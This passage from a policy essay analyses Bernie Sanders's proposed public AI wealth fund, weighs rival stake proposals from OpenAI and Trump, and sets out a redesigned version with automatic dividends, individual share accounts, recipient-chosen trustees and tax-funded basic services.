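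Some evidence supports this worry. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared government-owned American power plants, hospitals and water utilities with private ones. The government-owned ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. They were mostly local bodies that passed their costs on to voters, so the parallel isn't exact. Norway owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor and has a good reputation for regulating it, but separate agencies handle ownership and safety.

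A profit tax creates much the same temptation, because a government that takes 40% of AI profits also loses money when it restrains the companies. Ownership adds a vote inside the company, which could make safety rules easier to enforce if the commission cared about safety. But if people lived on the dividend, many would vote against a pause that halved it. Sanders would face this problem, because the superintelligence ban he wants could wipe out much of the fund's value.

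His bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies, which could get in the way of a pause. The clause is meant to stop the government from running the industry as a cartel, though American Action Forum doubts anyone could enforce it when the fund's board members all have the same goals. But if the clause worked, it might also stop the commission from making five companies delay their next models together, which none of them would want to do alone.

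### The rival proposals

OpenAI proposed its own public wealth fund in April 2026, and Sanders quotes the proposal in support of his bill. The fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. By July the company had discussed giving the Trump administration a 5% stake in itself. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reports that the talks were at an early stage. Sam Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

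If every company that Sanders would tax gave 5% of its stock, the public would own about $700 billion of stock, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person around $100. If OpenAI alone gave 5% and were worth $1 trillion, the annual payment would be about $7. Such small stakes wouldn't give the government control, but they could still make it reluctant to regulate companies it partly owns. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the same conflict.

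Trump has also shown interest. In early June he called a public stake in AI companies "a partnership with the American public" (Columbia Gorge News), and later that month he was still talking about making Americans rich this way (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but sixteen months later it didn't exist. In September he moved on to promising adults $5,000 each. ABC News' *Reality check -- you probably won't get a $5,000 Trump check* (2026) puts the cost at close to $1.3 trillion, nearly four times what Sanders's fund would pay in a year, and finds no sign that Congress would approve it.

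The British Labour politician Liam Byrne argued in *The Inequality of Wealth* (2024) for a national wealth fund that would help give every citizen some capital. Britain hosts few of the companies Sanders wants to tax, so its fund would have to buy most of its AI shares. A levy on foreign companies' AI revenue in Britain could pay for them.

None of these plans is known to have public support. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Americans were increasingly disillusioned with AI and the big technology companies, but people who distrust Altman may not want a president to have his votes.

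### A better version

Congress could keep Sanders's source of money but change most of what happens afterward. It should first drop the free shares that a company owes whenever it raises new capital. To keep its half, the fund could buy new shares at the price everyone else paid. It would have less to distribute in the years it bought shares, but companies could again spend $10 billion to build a data center worth $11 billion.

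The stake could also depend on what happens to wages. Osmonbekov describes a House bill that would tax AI companies at a rate that rises automatically with unemployment. Similarly, the fund could start with 10% of each company and gain a percentage point for every point that employee compensation fell as a share of national income. If compensation fell from 50% to 10%, the fund would reach 50%. Companies should place the extra shares with an independent trustee at the start, because they might be strong enough to refuse by the time the shares were due. The drawback is a much smaller payment in the meantime, about $200 a year. The figures below assume the full 50%.

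**Services as a floor.** Some services should be free whatever happens to the fund, because inflation or higher rents can erode the value of a cash payment. The British package of basic services would cost about 2.3% of output. The same share of US output is roughly $760 billion a year, more than twice what the fund could pay, and the British plan assumed a free health service that Americans don't have. The services therefore need their own tax. By Korinek and Lockwood's arithmetic, a consumption tax of about 3.5% would cover them, and the revenue wouldn't disappear if AI shares crashed. The average person would pay about $2,200 and receive the same amount in services, but someone with little to spend would receive much more than she paid.

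**Automatic dividends.** The simplest repair to the bill is to change "authorized to be appropriated" to "appropriated", so that checks go out without a yearly vote. Social Security already works this way. Half of the fund, $3.5 trillion, could pay each person about $515 a year, with a minimum of $300 that rises with prices. The fund would need permission to sell shares when companies paid too little in dividends, though regular sales would shrink the public's stake. Congress could also no longer spend the money on an emergency.

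**Shares in people's own names.** The other half of the fund could go into individual accounts, at about $10,300 each. The accounts would hold ordinary shares, but owners couldn't sell them or use them as collateral, and the shares would return to the pool when the owner died. A future Congress could redirect a common fund through the budget, but it would have to confiscate these shares openly. The drawback is that a woman facing eviction couldn't touch her $10,300, and the payments from her account would vary with the market.

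**Trustees chosen by recipients.** Each recipient would assign her votes, including her part of the common half, to one of several competing trustees, and could switch once a year. This takes the votes away from the president. Low turnout at electric cooperatives suggests that most people won't pay attention, so the votes of those who never choose should be split evenly among the trustees. That way, no trustee wins them by default. Trustees wouldn't be allowed to take money from AI companies. Some would probably still campaign on higher dividends and lax safety, so the safety regulator should be a separate agency with a budget that doesn't depend on the fund.

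**Open accounts.** The fund would publish what each company paid, what each trustee cost and how many people joined or left the list. Neither the trustees nor the companies would choose the auditors. Any recipient could sue over a missing payment or a broken rule, and the fund would pay her lawyer if she won. Running Norway's fund costs about 0.04% of its assets a year. At that rate, managing $7 trillion would cost around $8 per person a year, though running millions of accounts and handling lawsuits would add to the cost.

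The table shows what each person would get each year under the two versions. It assumes that the companies pay enough dividends or the fund sells enough shares, and that a permanent appropriation also covers the services.

| | Normal year | AI shares fall by 60% | Congress passes no budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | $1,030 | $410 | $0 |
| Better version: dividend | $515 | $300 | $515 |
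| Better version: own shares | $515 | $205 | $515 |
| Better version: services | $2,200 | $2,200 | $2,200 |

After a crash that large, the $300 minimum would take about 7% of the common half each year. If the shares never recovered but earned 5% a year after inflation, that half would run out in a little over twenty years.

The better version would be harder to pass than the original. Congress would give up its yearly control of the money, and the president would lose the power to appoint the people who vote the shares. Sanders would have to accept that the trustees might not want to slow AI down.
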